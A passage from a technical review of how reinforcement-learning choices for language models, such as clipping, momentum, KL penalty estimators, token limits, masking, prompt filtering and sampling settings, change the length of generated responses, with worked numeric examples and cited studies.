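Over 16 batches, responses with a positive advantage grew from 752 to 1,076 tokens (43%) under ReSPO and from 829 to 915 (10%) under VESPO. Both runs generated their first batch from the same starting model, so the initial 77-token difference is probably chance. VESPO's growth of 86 tokens is about as large as that difference, while ReSPO's growth of 324 is much larger. The researchers suggest that ReSPO learns more from long correct responses, but the two methods also weight incorrect responses differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether this caused the extra growth.

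Longer runs of 1,024 updates, again with 32 per batch, included GRPO and GSPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, 23% of answers with ReSPO were longer than 2,732 tokens but ended before the 16,384-token limit, compared with 13% with VESPO, 1.5% with GRPO and 1.1% with GSPO. With each of the four methods, 11% to 13% of answers hit the limit.

GRPO, VESPO and ReSPO used the same advantages and averaged the loss over tokens in the same way, so they computed the same gradient on the first update of each batch. The large differences in length must have come from how the methods treated the responses on the other 31 updates.

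### Momentum carries updates past the limit

Clipping removes a token's gradient but doesn't stop the policy from moving, because AdamW bases each step on a running average of past gradients (momentum). Fontana and colleagues calculate that, with common settings, if every gradient becomes zero once the policy reaches the clipping limit, the next step is still about 92% as large as the last one before clipping, and the fifth is about two thirds as large. Together, these five steps move the policy about as far as four steps of the pre-clipping size.

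This is an upper estimate for most training, because other responses in the mini-batch still contribute gradients that can change the direction. The analysis does not include measurements of response length. Momentum does not inherently make responses longer or shorter, but it can prolong a change already under way. For example, if updates have been making the stop token less likely, momentum can keep lowering its probability after clipping has removed the gradients that caused the decline.

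### With only one update per batch

If developers use each batch for only one update, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on responses of any length. GRPO and GSPO then compute the same gradient, and VESPO and ReSPO give every response a weight of 1. Momentum still carries over from earlier batches, but it can't trigger clipping.

Importance ratios equal 1 on the first update only if the probabilities for the old and current policy are computed the same way. Zheng and colleagues, who designed GSPO, note that the software that generates responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Developers usually recompute the old probabilities with the training software. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to skip this step, but doing so can make the ratios differ from 1 even on the first update.

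Length division and errors in the baseline, by contrast, affect length from the first update. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute GSPO's shrinking responses to clipping and length division together. They argue that clipping creates an imbalance between correct and incorrect responses, which length division turns into shorter answers. With one update per batch, their GRPO and GSPO runs would have followed the same gradient, and any difference in length would have been due to chance.

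## Does a KL penalty shorten or lengthen responses?

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on each batch, but many small steps can still take it far from where it started. A KL penalty limits this total drift by subtracting from the expected reward β times the KL divergence between the policy π and the reference policy π_ref. This divergence is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses y to prompts x.

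### The best policy under a KL penalty

As earlier sections explained, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Adding up all responses of length T gives

share of length T ∝ reference model's share of length T × average of e^(reward/β) at length T

If rewards have the same distribution at every length, the last factor is constant and cancels, so the best policy has the reference model's length distribution.

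A policy trained with a KL penalty can shift toward long answers even when short and long answers have the same mean reward. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are short and always score 0.5, while the other half are long and score 0 or 1 with equal chance. With β = 0.5, the factor e^(reward/β) is e¹ = 2.72 for short answers and averages (e⁰ + e²)/2 = 4.19 for long ones. The share of long answers therefore rises from 50% to 4.19/(2.72 + 4.19) = 61%. It rises to 99% with β = 0.1, but only to 51% with β = 2. Long answers gain share because the policy favors the ones that score 1, which make up 88% of its long answers at β = 0.5.

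The reward drives this growth, and the KL penalty limits it. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward would write only long answers that score 1. With β = 0.5, 61% of the best policy's answers are long.

The effect requires graded rewards, such as those from a learned reward model. With a reward of 0 or 1, the success rate determines the whole reward distribution, so two lengths with the same success rate keep their relative shares. The policy must also be able to influence the outcome. If a coin flip after each long answer decided its score, every long answer would have an expected reward of 0.5, and the best share of long answers would stay at 50%. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* gives a similar example, where applying the exponential formula to random outcomes produces a target success rate that no policy can reach.

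A KL penalty can also favor short answers when their rewards vary more. Suppose the reward is the share of words that a reward model marks as good, and the reference model picks a good word half the time. The mean reward is 0.5 at every length, but short answers vary more around it. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of 50-word answers by about 2.2 times as much as that of 100-word answers. A longer answer needs more changed words to reach the same share, and each change adds to the divergence.

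### How training code estimates the divergence

Training code can't sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let r be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The table shows three common estimators for a policy that gives two tokens 50% each and a reference model that gives them 40% and 60%.

| Estimator | Formula | First token | Second token | Average |
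|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log r | 0.2231 | −0.1823 | 0.0204 |
| K2 | (log r)² / 2 | 0.0249 | 0.0166 | 0.0208 |
| K3 | r − 1 − log r | 0.0231 | 0.0177 | 0.0204 |

The true divergence is 0.0204. K1 and K3 are right on average, and K3 varies much less from token to token.

The code can either sum these estimates over a response and subtract β times the sum from its reward, as PPO traditionally does, or add the estimates to the loss and differentiate them, as GRPO does. These methods give different gradients, as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The policy affects the divergence both through the ratio r and through which responses it produces, but differentiating the estimates captures only the first effect.

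*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the average gradients for K1 and K3 in both positions. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that K2 has the wrong average value but gives the right gradient when differentiated, although in a sequence this holds only for each token's own divergence. The table adds what these gradients imply for length. "Swapped" means the divergence of the reference model from the policy, averaged over the reference model's probabilities.

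| Version | Average gradient | Implied effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Exact | Favors stopping before text that would diverge |
| K3 in the reward | Exact, minus each token's swapped divergence | Favors stopping early, with little to hold the stop probability in place |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | None, unless the loss divides by response length |
| K2 in the loss | Each token's own divergence | Pulls the stop probability toward the reference model's |
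| K3 in the loss | Each token's swapped divergence | Pulls the stop probability toward the reference model's |

These results hold for the first update on each batch. On later updates the responses come from an older policy, and none of these versions is exact.

### What each version does to long responses

A KL penalty in the reward adds up the divergence over all of a response's tokens. If each token adds 0.01 to the divergence on average and β is 0.04, the penalty is 0.04 for a 100-token response and 0.4 for a 1,000-token response. Stopping avoids the penalty on later tokens, so the exact gradient can favor stopping even when the policy's stop probability already equals the reference model's.

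A penalty in the loss misses this, because it ignores how a token affects the divergence of later tokens. With K3, the gradient of the penalty at each position with respect to the log-odds of stopping is

q − q_ref

where q is the policy's stop probability and q_ref is the reference model's, given the same text so far. The penalty makes stopping less likely if the policy stops too readily and more likely if it continues too long. How far the policy's other word choices have drifted makes no difference.

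A KL penalty may not prevent a response from growing through added checks. If the policy learns to write "Wait, let me check", the reference model, given those words, may also continue with a check. The penalty then discourages those few words but hardly discourages the long check that follows them.

Standard GRPO averages the K3 estimate of KL over a response's tokens. A token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token response, but GRPO also divides the token's advantage by response length, so the balance between reward and penalty at each token is the same at every length. If the averaged penalty were part of the reward instead, the model could lower a response's penalty by adding text that the reference model would have written anyway.

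Putting K1 in the loss can even lengthen responses. It gives every token an extra advantage of −β, which has no effect on average unless the loss is divided by response length. With that division, it acts like a baseline that is too high by β, which favors longer responses, as an earlier section showed.

Swapping the divergence also changes the best policy. For whole responses, Tang and Munos give the new optimum as

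π(y | x) = β × π_ref(y | x) / (c − reward)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with β = 0.5, the share of long answers becomes 66% instead of 61%. K3 in the loss doesn't reach exactly this optimum, because it applies the swap token by token to text that the policy wrote.

In experiments on mathematics problems, Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the loss often made training unstable, and that K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient they tried. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored a relative 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions when trained with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss.

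Tang and Munos found little difference between using K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference model. The difference was large when they trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it was far from at the start. Neither study compared response lengths, so the length effects in the table are predictions from the formulas.

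### Does it matter if long responses count less?

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proposes using least squares to fit an equation that holds under the best policy, instead of differentiating an estimate of the divergence. In this equation, β times a response's log ratio equals its reward minus a constant for the prompt. Because the method uses least squares, it can weight responses by length without changing the equation.

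Dividing each response's squared error by its length doesn't change the optimal policy, because that policy has zero error on every response. A real model may not be able to reach zero error everywhere. It then has to accept more error on some responses to reduce it on others, and a 100-token response counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token response with the same error. The model will therefore tend to fit short responses more closely.

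By contrast, averaging the log ratio over tokens changes the target, as it does in DPO. The paper supports its claims about length weights with proofs, not training runs.

### Stronger and weaker penalties in preference training

A KL penalty may restrain length only weakly, because writing more can add little divergence. Suppose response lengths follow an exponential distribution and the policy changes only its stop probability. Raising the mean length from m₀ to m then produces a divergence of

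m/m₀ − 1 − log(m/m₀)

Doubling the mean response length adds 0.31 nats of KL divergence, which reduces the reward by 0.012 at β = 0.04. A tenfold increase adds only 6.7 nats, a penalty of 0.27. If the reward model scores longer responses modestly higher, the gain can easily exceed this penalty.

Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 in their PPO runs and found that larger values kept training from converging. Under the earlier formula for a fixed bonus per token, tripling the coefficient should have cut length growth to a third. Growth fell further than that on WebGPT, from 130 tokens to 20, but rose slightly on RLCD, from 35 to 38.

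The stronger penalty lowered the final reward on RLCD from 5.5 to 5.2 but did not reduce the growth in length. This is what one would expect if adding length was among the ways to earn reward with the least KL penalty. By the formula above, growth from 59 to 97 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.018 even at β = 0.12.

The KL penalty had a clearer effect when the reward measured only length. Removing it raised mean response length from 118 to 167 tokens on WebGPT and from 98 to 163 on RLCD. The longer responses had lower win rates against the starting model, at 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, compared with 56% and 64% with the penalty. This supports the researchers' hypothesis that the penalty discouraged empty padding.

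Under DPO, a smaller β gave longer answers, but Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and length across their runs. Runs with a length term and a small β gave answers as short as those from standard DPO with β = 0.5, but diverged significantly more from the reference model. A policy can evidently diverge a great deal without giving longer answers, so limiting divergence is an imprecise way to control length.

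### Reasoning training with and without a penalty

Developers of reasoning models often omit the KL penalty, partly to let responses grow. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used no KL penalty in the reward or the loss, and response length and reward rose steadily. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that Hu and colleagues' comparison runs showed that a penalty can significantly restrict this growth.

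A penalty doesn't always prevent growth, however. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened greatly even though DeepSeek's version of GRPO includes K3 in the loss.

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on translation between English and Chinese. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to reason before translating, and a learned metric scored the translations. They compared β = 0.01 with β = 0, repeating the experiment three times. Without the penalty, responses first became shorter, then fluctuated and trended upward. They concluded that the penalty constrains length but not gains in quality.

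Most of the improvement in translation came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown much. In a separate test, a model trained to translate without being required to reason did about as well as the reasoning model. On the metric used as the reward, both scored 70.8 from Chinese to English, and from English to Chinese the model without required reasoning scored 69.6 and the reasoning model 69.4. The growth that the penalty prevented would therefore probably have done little to improve translation.

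Even a small coefficient can have a strong effect. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with K3 in the loss and β = 0.001, then continuing with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the divergence fell rapidly toward zero. A policy with no divergence has the same length distribution as its reference model, so a penalty this strong would undo changes in length along with any others. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* adds that accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much, and the Skywork developers dropped the penalty for their released models.

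When training shortens responses, a KL penalty keeps them longer than they would otherwise be. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for confidence in their own outputs instead of for correct answers. With one such reward, called self-certainty, responses to coding problems became drastically shorter. A KL penalty moderately slowed the shortening, and responses were longer at the end of training than without it.

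In all of these comparisons, the penalty kept response length closer to its starting value. It limits growth whether the cause is a flawed reward, useful reasoning or a bias in the loss. Extra growth after a developer removes the penalty therefore doesn't indicate which of these caused it.

Fatemi and colleagues found that responses shrank when they ran GRPO on unsolvable problems, which is harder to explain. They attribute the shrinkage to the KL penalty, since every advantage was zero. But the gradient of K3 in the loss is also zero while the policy equals the reference model, so this form of the penalty could not have started the change by itself. Tiny numerical differences between the two models' probabilities might have started it, because AdamW can turn even very small gradients into steps of normal size.

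## How do sampling limits and filtering change response length?

Before training code computes a loss, it samples responses, cuts off those that reach the length limit, scores the results and selects which ones to train on. Each of these steps can affect how long the model's responses become.

| Step | How length enters | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature and top-p alter the chance of drawing the stop token | Which responses count |
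| Token limit | An unfinished response usually earns no reward | The reward |
| Penalty near the limit | A long response loses part of its reward | The reward |
| Masking | Unfinished responses drop out of the loss | Which responses count |
| Prompt filtering | Easy prompts, which often have short answers, drop out | Which responses count |
| Collection | Short responses finish first | Which responses count |

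A token limit or a length penalty affects response length by changing the reward. The other steps leave each response's reward unchanged, so their effects on length are optimizer-driven.

### Scoring unfinished responses as failures

A token limit favors shorter responses if unfinished ones score as failures. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems under different limits. Higher limits made responses grow faster and end up longer. Models that spent too long under a low limit barely recovered after the researchers raised it.

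Responses can also get shorter during training under a fixed limit. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model solved several problems within one shared token limit. The mean length of these joint responses fell from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens during training, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. This fits the study's argument that using tokens on one problem leaves fewer for the others.

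### What masking removes

*DAPO* (2025) argues that scoring unfinished responses as failures adds noise, because a response with sound reasoning can lose its reward just for being long. The paper proposes overlong filtering, which masks unfinished responses so that they don't affect the loss.

Suppose 60% of the responses to a prompt have 1,000 tokens, 20% have 4,000, and 20% hit a limit of 8,000 without an answer. Half of the finished responses at each length are correct. The mean reward is 0.4, so the average advantage is +0.1 for finished responses and −0.4 for unfinished ones.

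Masking sets the advantage of unfinished responses to zero, but its effect on finished responses depends on whether the baseline includes the unfinished ones. kalomaze points out in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that DAPO computes the group's baseline before masking, so unfinished responses still lower it. The finished responses therefore keep their average advantage of +0.1. If the baseline included only finished responses, it would be 0.5 and their average advantage would be zero.

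The table shows how the mean length changes, in relative units, if probabilities can move freely and the loss is not divided by response length. In the last column, 40% of the 1,000-token responses and 80% of the 4,000-token responses are correct, which leaves the mean reward at 0.4.

| Treatment of unfinished responses | Success unrelated to length | Longer finished responses succeed more |
|---|---|---|
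| Scored as failures | −500 | −320 |
| Masked, baseline from all responses | −100 | +80 |
| Masked, baseline from finished responses | 0 | +180 |

When success is unrelated to length, DAPO's form of masking removes 80% of the push toward shorter responses. The rest remains because raising the probability of finished responses lowers that of unfinished ones. The fraction that remains equals the share of responses that are unfinished, which is 20% here. With length division, about 70% would remain, because dividing by length already gives the longest responses little weight.

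When longer finished responses succeed more often, masking the unfinished ones makes responses grow when they would otherwise shrink. This growth is optimizer-driven, even though the longer answers are better, because the exact gradient includes the unfinished responses and would shorten responses overall.

### Experiments with masking

The clearest measurements come from Li and colleagues, who masked a random share of the unfinished responses in their programming study, excluding those that gave a wrong answer or ended in repetition. When they masked a larger share, responses grew faster and settled closer to the limit. Masking 30% of the eligible responses produced about as much growth as masking every unfinished response. In the worked example, masking 30% would remove only about a quarter of the push toward shorter responses. Feedback may explain the larger effect in the study, since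 longer responses hit the limit more often and so more of them can be masked.

Full masking raised accuracy quickly, but accuracy then fell rapidly. Partial masking was more stable and ended with higher accuracy than full masking or no masking.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also compared masking unfinished responses with penalizing them. The model trained with penalties wrote more concisely and still scored higher, particularly on programming.

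The effect of masking may depend on the limit. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), models trained with a limit of 20,000 tokens wrote longer responses with masking than without it. With a limit of 8,000, masking was associated with shorter responses, but it is unclear whether these were shorter than without masking or only shorter than under the larger limit. The worked example can explain a difference between the two limits, because a tighter limit leaves more responses unfinished, and more of the downward push then remains after masking.

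The same study found that masking unfinished responses helped instruction-tuned models. The share of unfinished responses that were stuck in repetition and unable to stop grew without masking but stayed low with it. Penalizing unfinished responses therefore doesn't reliably teach a model when to stop.

### The objection to masking

kalomaze objects that masking trains a model on a distribution of responses that it won't follow once deployed. Users don't discard long responses, so the model needs to learn to avoid them, and masking is "the absence of pressure" to do so.

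The mathematics supports this objection. If the baseline comes from finished responses, the average masked update follows the gradient of the success rate among finished responses. A policy that finished only 1% of its responses would be perfect by this measure if those were all correct, but the success rate that users see also depends on how often the model finishes. The objection is weaker if the deployed model has a higher token limit, because some responses that training cuts off would then reach a correct answer.

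kalomaze cites Open-R1, an open project from Hugging Face that used masking, as a possible example of harm. Its rewards rose while its benchmark results got worse. The developers reported that the problem went away when they raised the batch size from 32 to 128 prompts. kalomaze doubts that their plots show this, but concedes that too many other factors differed to blame masking.

### A gradual penalty near the limit

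DAPO also introduced a penalty that does discourage long responses. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The limit is 20,480 tokens, and over the last 4,096 of these a response loses

(length − 16,384) / 4,096

A correct response of 18,432 tokens receives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and a response that reaches the limit unfinished receives −2. The penalty is the same for responses of 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, so it directly discourages only the longest responses.

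The DAPO researchers added their changes to GRPO one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36% with masking, to 38% with a higher upper clipping limit, and to 41% with the gradual penalty. Each gain may depend on the changes already in place. The researchers didn't report how masking or the penalty affected response length. The best run didn't use masking, according to documentation that kalomaze quotes from verl, the training library behind DAPO.

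### Dropping prompts with uniform results

DAPO's dynamic sampling drops every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. Similar filters can discard much of what a model writes. In a production run that *ARC* (2026) describes, the share of prompts left after filtering fell from 53% to 27% over 88 steps.

In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems with several methods. Training responses were longer with DAPO and their own method, NGRPO, both of which drop prompts whose responses are all correct. They attribute this to the remaining problems, which are harder and require longer reasoning.

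Filtering out easy prompts can raise the average length of training responses even if the policy doesn't change. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with responses of 400 tokens, and half are hard, with responses of 1,200. Dropping the easy prompts raises the average from 800 to 1,200 tokens. The evaluation results support this explanation, because DAPO's responses to test problems became steadily shorter, as did those of GRPO and PPO.

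In standard GRPO, filtering out groups with equal rewards doesn't change the average direction of the policy gradient, because those groups contribute nothing to it. Replacing them with groups whose rewards differ only makes the update larger and less noisy. Switching to a harder dataset can change the direction, because the new prompts bring new advantages. Li and colleagues found that responses grew faster and ended longer on a harder set of programming problems.

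DAPO's filter can remove some of the pressure to write less when it is combined with the gradual length penalty. The filter checks only correctness, so it drops a group in which every response is correct, even if the penalty gives those responses different rewards that would have contributed to the gradient.

NGRPO could also lengthen responses because it keeps prompts with only wrong responses and computes the advantages as if the group also contained one response with the maximum reward. In a group of eight wrong responses, each then has an advantage of −0.35. This has the same effect as setting the baseline too high, which favors longer responses because NGRPO's loss divides by length. Its responses to test problems first shortened and then held steady while DAPO's kept shrinking, which fits this explanation. Nan and colleagues instead link length in evaluation to how randomly the policy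 chooses tokens.

### Temperature and top-p

Training code sometimes samples from a modified version of the policy's probabilities. Temperature sampling raises each token's probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results, so a temperature below 1 favors likely tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a total probability of p.

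Temperature and top-p sampling can both change when a response ends. Suppose a policy has a 1% probability of stopping at each position and otherwise always continues with the same token. Its responses average 100 tokens at a temperature of 1, about 2,100 at 0.6, and 47 at 1.2. With top-p sampling at p = 0.95, it never stops, because the other token's probability already exceeds 95% and the stop token is filtered out. The effect should be smaller in real models, where stopping is usually very likely at a natural ending and very unlikely elsewhere.

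Using different temperatures for sampling and training can also distort the gradient. If the code samples at a temperature of 0.6 but computes gradients at 1, subtracting a baseline changes the average gradient. An error in the baseline can then change response length, even without dividing by length. Li and colleagues' method avoids this mismatch by also using the sampling temperature in the probability ratio.

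These effects on length have been argued for but not measured. Li and colleagues trained models at temperatures as high as 1.8, but their temperature results cover diversity, stability and performance, not length. Nan and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If they trained with other settings, that could explain part of the difference between training and evaluation lengths.

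### Short responses finish first

Most responses finish long before the slowest ones. *RollPacker* (2025) measured response lengths for a 14-billion-parameter model on three kinds of tasks. Three quarters of the responses had at most 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest reached about 16,000. Waiting for the longest responses leaves processors idle, so many systems start the update without them.

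A training system can start more responses than it needs and cancel the slowest. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent to work in a computer terminal, describes a step in which the system cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. It warns that cancelling attempts can favor faster tasks, and that the model learns nothing from partial progress on a hard task if the system cancels the attempt.

Asynchronous systems delay long responses instead of losing them, because generation continues while the policy trains. Suppose a system keeps 100 responses in progress, and new responses are equally likely to take one minute or ten. About 100 short responses finish before the first long one. But over a long run, short and long responses arrive in equal numbers, because every response eventually finishes.

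*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the bias toward short responses as strongest early in training. Its developers can discard short responses that finish early and limit how many responses from each dataset are in progress. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that too many short responses could create spurious correlations between length and reward. Its developers generate several batches of responses before the first update, then fill each batch with responses from the whole range of lengths. *LoongSage* (2026), a training framework, has a setting that holds back finished groups until older ones have caught up.

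These reports argue that finishing order biases training, but they don't measure its effect on response length. The closest measurement is from two asynchronous runs in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), where the number of training steps for each task stayed within two of the median. Fast tasks therefore didn't crowd out slow ones, but short or long responses to the same task could still have been overrepresented.

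Whether training on a batch of short responses makes the policy write less depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the mean reward of those same responses, their advantages cancel and the update doesn't favor brevity in general. If the baseline comes from a value model that also accounts for slow failures, the early responses earn more than the baseline on average, so the update favors short responses. Schwab cautions that the formula for the average length-divided update may not hold when completion time determines which responses enter a batch.

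Training methods can also select responses by length deliberately. Nohara and colleagues describe GFPO, a variant of GRPO that samples extra responses to each prompt and trains only on the shortest, or on those with the most reward per token. Long correct responses that are filtered out are not reinforced, which removes one source of length growth without changing the reward.

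## Do reasoning models write more because longer reasoning is more often right?

A reward that only checks the final answer can still lengthen responses if longer reasoning is more often right. Developers of reasoning models usually explain the growth in response length this way. The explanation is hard to test because difficult problems lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes.

### Two readings of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

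*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO. The reward came from rule-based checks of each response's answer and format, weighted equally. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses to the training problems grew steadily longer. The researchers conclude that the model learned to solve problems by thinking for longer. It increasingly reconsidered its steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

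Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that some of this growth came instead from dividing each response's loss by its length. Guo and colleagues' own account doesn't make clear whether they did this. DeepSeek's original 2024 description of GRPO includes the division, but the formula printed for DeepSeek-R1-Zero does not. Taken literally, that formula rules out the division as a cause, but it may just be shorthand, since it treats each response as a single unit and doesn't show tokens.

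A change during training supports the first reading. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. Length was bound to rise, because responses that the old limit would have cut off could now continue. The jump in accuracy suggests that some of them then reached the right answer. This is good evidence that the longest responses were useful, but it does little to explain why shorter ones grew earlier in training.

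Other developers also raised the limit in stages. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that the DeepScaleR project went from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and that performance improved each time. But each stage also added more training, so the higher limit may not explain all of the improvement. Responses don't always grow to the limit, either. In another project, Light-R1, they settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000.

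DeepSeek's setup also did little to restrain length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025 preprint) notes that a KL penalty in the reward, as in PPO, may keep responses from growing. DeepSeek instead put the penalty in the loss and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never held responses near their original length for long.

### The same loss on different tasks

The GSPO runs by Liu, Yin and colleagues, described in the first section, suggest that whether responses grow depends on the task as well as the loss. With the same loss, responses became much shorter on ViRL39K, a broad set of questions with charts and diagrams, but grew when the researchers added DAPO-MATH-17K, whose mathematics problems require more complex reasoning.

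Adding problems with long answers raises the average length immediately. If the average keeps growing while the mix of problems stays the same, the policy must have started to write more.

The harder problems probably also lowered the success rate, which matters because GSPO's gradient divides by response length. As an earlier section showed, low accuracy alone doesn't lengthen responses under length division, but many short wrong guesses can. The comparison therefore supports a reward effect but doesn't prove it. Repeating it with LUSPO, which removes the division, would have been more conclusive.

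Responses can also shrink when the reward checks only the answer and its format. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, a GRPO run with this reward produced responses whose length held steady briefly and then fell almost to zero. The researchers describe this as a shortcut to answers without reasoning. The reward could explain the drop if short answers had been right more often than long ones, but this is less likely because the researchers link the stable length of their full method to its gains in accuracy.

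### Training on easy and hard problems

Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, varied the difficulty of the training problems. They sorted Geometry 3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, by how often a model solved each problem in eight attempts. About 35% of the problems were easy (solved in at least 75% of attempts) and 40% were hard (solved in at most 25%). GRPO training on only the hard problems made responses much longer but barely improved accuracy. Training on only the easy ones made responses shorter and improved accuracy.

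Responses may grow longer on hard problems because those problems take more steps to solve, so longer attempts earn more reward. The growth may also come from length division, which acts on wrong answers, since hard problems produce more of them. Xiao and colleagues favor the second explanation.

The small gain in accuracy fits their view, since accuracy should have improved more if longer attempts were succeeding more often. But the gain could also be small because GRPO learns little from hard problems, where many groups of sampled answers contain no correct one.

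In a more informative experiment, the same researchers rewarded correct answers for being longer in one run and shorter in another. This changed response length greatly but had little effect on accuracy. Longer reasoning was therefore not much more likely to be right on these problems, so better accuracy is unlikely to explain why responses grew longer on the hard set.

### Why wrong answers are longer

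Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, but this may be partly because harder problems lead to both longer responses and more errors. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers were longer on three datasets and linked excessive reasoning to errors, but it also found that responses get longer as problems get harder. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 318 tokens on easy geometry problems and 412 on hard ones, while its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 5.5%.

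Differences in problem difficulty can make wrong answers longer on average than correct ones, even when longer reasoning helps on every problem. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to easy problems and 100 to hard ones.

| Problems | Answer length | Number of answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 80 | 90% |
| Easy | 1,500 | 20 | 95% |
| Hard | 500 | 20 | 10% |
| Hard | 1,500 | 80 | 30% |

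Wrong answers average 1,187 tokens and right ones 868. Overall, 74% of the short answers are correct, compared with 43% of the long ones. But within each of the two kinds of problem, long answers are correct more often. They do worse overall because a larger share of them are answers to the harder kind. The baseline compares responses to the same prompt, so the exact gradient would make responses longer.

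Comparing answers to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but long answers can still look worse than they are. *Re²* (2026), which sampled 128 responses to each problem, suggests that a poor start makes a response both longer and more likely to fail. To test this, the researchers cut wrong responses short at various points and had models continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% already reduced accuracy significantly. Continuing from a longer part reduced it further.

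An early mistake can cause both a longer response and a wrong answer, even if the extra reasoning helps. Suppose half of the attempts at a problem start well, end after 500 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half contain an early mistake. Half of these stop at 500 tokens and are right 5% of the time, while the rest continue checking until 1,500 tokens and are right 25% of the time. Overall, 62% of the short responses are right, compared with 25% of the long ones.

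After a mistake, however, continuing succeeds five times as often as stopping. The exact gradient compares possible next tokens given the same text so far, so it favors continuing after a mistake. It also favors avoiding the mistake, which would shorten responses. Whether responses get longer or shorter overall depends on which of these the model learns more easily.

Failures also lengthen the work of agents, which use tools over several turns. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with tools, using a version of GRPO. Accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a baseline without tools. As a smaller share of tool calls ran successfully, the model made more calls in wrong attempts and about the same number in right ones. It was more likely to call a tool again after a failed call than after a successful one.

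The loss in this study used token aggregation, so length division can't have caused the widening gap between wrong and right attempts. Such a gap therefore doesn't prove length division. Comparing two losses on the same problems gives better evidence. Nohara and colleagues did this and found a large gap under length division on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

### Where accuracy peaks

In their main experiments, Nohara and colleagues measured how accuracy varies with the response length that training produces. They trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and one of them on programming as well. In some runs they did not control length, and used either length division or token aggregation. In others they favored short correct answers or penalized every token, at different strengths.

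In many settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with a length penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per response, and 19.5% without one, using over 12,000. Doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens didn't change the pattern for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so unfinished answers didn't cause the decline.

AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, was an exception. There, accuracy increased with length across the whole range for two models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

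Rewarding only correct answers thus made Qwen3-4B-Base write longer responses than was best for AIME 2024. The loss function may have contributed, but the model may also have learned to reason at length on hard training problems and then done so on all problems. The AIME 2025 results fit the second explanation.

When responses were longer, the model's most frequent answer to a problem was right more often, even where average accuracy fell. But individual answers also differed from that answer more often. Longer reasoning can therefore make a majority vote over many answers more accurate while making a single answer less accurate. The training reward scores single answers, so it doesn't increase when only the majority vote improves.

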